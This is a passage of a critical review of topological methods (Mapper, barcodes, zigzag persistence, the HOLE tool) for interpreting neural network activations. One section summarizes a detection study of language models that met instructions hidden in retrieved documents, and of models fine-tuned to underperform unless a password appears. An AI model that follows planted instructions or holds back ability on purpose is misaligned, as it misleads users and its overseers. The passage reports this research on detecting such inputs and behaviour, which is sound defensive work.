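Suppose the data form a ring of radius 1, the function is height, and the analyst divides the heights into three overlapping ranges: −1 to −0.3, −0.5 to 0.5, and 0.3 to 1. The bottom and top ranges each contain one cluster, while the middle range contains two, one on each side. Mapper links clusters that share points, which gives a loop of four nodes. With a single range from −1 to 1, it gives one node and no loop. The graph therefore depends on the analyst's choices. *HOLE* describes two interactive tools based on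 Mapper: TopoAct, for exploring the activations of one layer, and TopoBERT, for seeing how fine-tuning reorganizes word representations in BERT.

*Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) extends Mapper to a whole network. The method groups the outputs, traces them back to the groups of points that produced them in each layer, and follows these groups through the network. In practice, it joins nearby points in each layer at a chosen scale.

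Paluzo-Hidalgo also relates linear separability to a *simplicial complex*, the general name for structures like the Vietoris–Rips complex. If a hyperplane separates two finite classes, one can draw a ball around every point so that no ball from one class meets a ball from the other. Joining the points whose balls overlap then gives a complex in which no edge connects the two classes. But one can also build such a complex for two concentric rings, which no line separates, so its existence does not show that the classes are linearly separable.

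The first experiment used two concentric rings and a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The network classified every point correctly. The barcodes showed two persistent loops at both the input and the hidden layer, but the tracking method indicated that only one loop carried over to the hidden layer, while the other disappeared and a new one formed.

The apparent change in the rings must come from the finite sample or from the chosen scales, which were 0.5 at the input and 0.4 at the hidden layer. Like Olah's tanh layers, a sigmoid layer preserves both rings unless its weights flatten them onto a line. The rings would overlap there, but this network classified every point correctly.

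In the second experiment, a network with four hidden layers classified 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions as normal or concerning. All the topological changes occurred in its first three layers. Paluzo-Hidalgo took this as a sign that the network was too large and trained one with a single hidden layer, which reached an accuracy of 0.96. This is a practical use of the method, but researchers could also look for redundant layers by fitting a linear probe to each layer or by training a smaller network.

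### Barcodes of language-model activations

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared normal and adversarial inputs in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Some adversarial inputs had instructions hidden in a retrieved document. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

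For each layer, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 normal activations and 64 samples of 4,096 adversarial ones. They computed a barcode for each sample and summarized it in 41 numbers, such as the number of loops and the average length of the bars. After removing largely redundant numbers, they fitted a logistic regression to the rest. For hidden instructions in Mistral 7B, the regression classified every test sample correctly at all five layers examined.

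The linear baselines classified single activations. At layer 1, logistic regression was 87.0% accurate and linear discriminant analysis was 99.5% accurate. From layer 16 onwards, both scored 100%. Fay and colleagues say the barcodes generally do better, especially in early layers, but the comparison is uneven because each barcode draws on 4,096 activations.

Suppose the normal and adversarial activations differ on average by a tenth of a standard deviation along some direction. A threshold on one activation would classify about 52% of cases correctly, but a threshold on the average of 4,096 activations would classify more than 99.9% correctly. A fairer baseline would therefore be a simple statistic of the same 4,096 activations.

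The most informative of the 41 numbers was the average scale at which separate pieces merge, which was larger for adversarial inputs. This is the average link length in the minimum spanning tree, so it changes when the activations are rescaled. Adversarial activations also had fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and persisted over a wider range of scales. Greater spread among the adversarial activations could explain much of this pattern. The experiment compares activations without altering their arrangement, so it does not test whether the spread affects what the model does.

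### Following pieces through the layers

Counting the loops at each layer does not show whether the same loops persist from one layer to the next. Suppose points a, b, c and d form a loop in one layer, and in the next layer that loop is gone but points e, f, g and h form a new one. The count is 1 in both layers, even though the loops are different.

*Zigzag persistence* can tell these cases apart. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies it by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours in every layer, then keeping the links that two consecutive layers share. A loop present in those shared links continues from one layer to the next. In the example, the layers share no loop, so the output is two short bars instead of one long bar. As with the step-counting distance of Naitzat and colleagues, uniform scaling does not change the result, but stretching one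 coordinate can. According to Fay and colleagues, the study also uses the bars to measure how similar layers are and to decide which layers to remove.

The simpler HOLE tool tracks only connected pieces, at every scale within each layer, and displays them with the class labels. The HOLE paper acknowledges that the merging of pieces matches single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. The tool mainly adds linked displays for comparing layers.

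In one experiment, the developers examined a fine-tuned vision transformer using 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 from each class. They scored the pieces in each layer in two ways. *Purity* is the share of images whose class is the most common one in their piece. To compute *homogeneity*, they counted the most images of each class found in a single piece, added these counts, and divided by the total number of images. Purity was above 0.95 in every layer. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11.

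The high purity is not very informative, because 200 images in 200 separate pieces have a purity of 1 whatever their labels. The rise in homogeneity is more informative. The tool uses the scale with the best weighted average of purity and homogeneity. With shuffled labels, that scale would leave almost every image in its own piece, and homogeneity would stay near 10/200 = 0.05.

The result also passes some of the other checks. HOLE measures the angle between activations, so doubling them does not affect the measurement. It also finds the pieces in the full space before projecting them for display. But low homogeneity in an early layer does not mean that a linear readout would fail there, since two classes can lie close together on opposite sides of a hyperplane.

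The developers also reduced the precision of the network's weights to 8 bits. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.0%, and homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61, which means the classes had become more fragmented. But the lower precision affected the whole network, so this result does not show that the fragmentation caused the drop in accuracy.

### Exploration without better prediction

Defenders of topological tools can answer that prediction is the wrong standard for judging them. Fay and colleagues, who describe their main aim as interpretation, accept that linear probes separate normal from adversarial activations very well, but argue that the probes do not explain how the two groups differ in shape. An exploratory tool can be useful if it leads to a good experiment, even when it predicts no better than a probe. For example, the weekday circle, a picture of seven points, led to several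 years of informative interventions.

Critics can reply that the same example shows that a picture is not enough. Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B contradicted two ideas the circle had suggested, that models add days by rotating it and that the arcs between days represent intermediate times. An exploratory finding may not need to improve prediction, but researchers still need to check it against shuffled data and simple measures, and they need an intervention before concluding that the network uses it. The weekday circle also came from sparse autoencoders and principal components, so it is not a success for barcodes or Mapper.

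The best remaining argument for the topological tools is that simpler methods may miss more complicated shapes. Engels and colleagues examined their groups two coordinates at a time. They are unsure why they found so few interpretable features, but one possible explanation they list is that most such features have more than two dimensions. A concept with two independent cycles, such as the hour and the weekday together, could form the surface of a doughnut. Given enough points, persistent homology could detect that surface without anyone guessing its equation. For image classifiers, though, there is little evidence so far that finding such shapes helps. HOLE leaves out loops because a loop describes the shape of one class, not its separation from the others, and it reports no case in which loops helped interpret a classifier.
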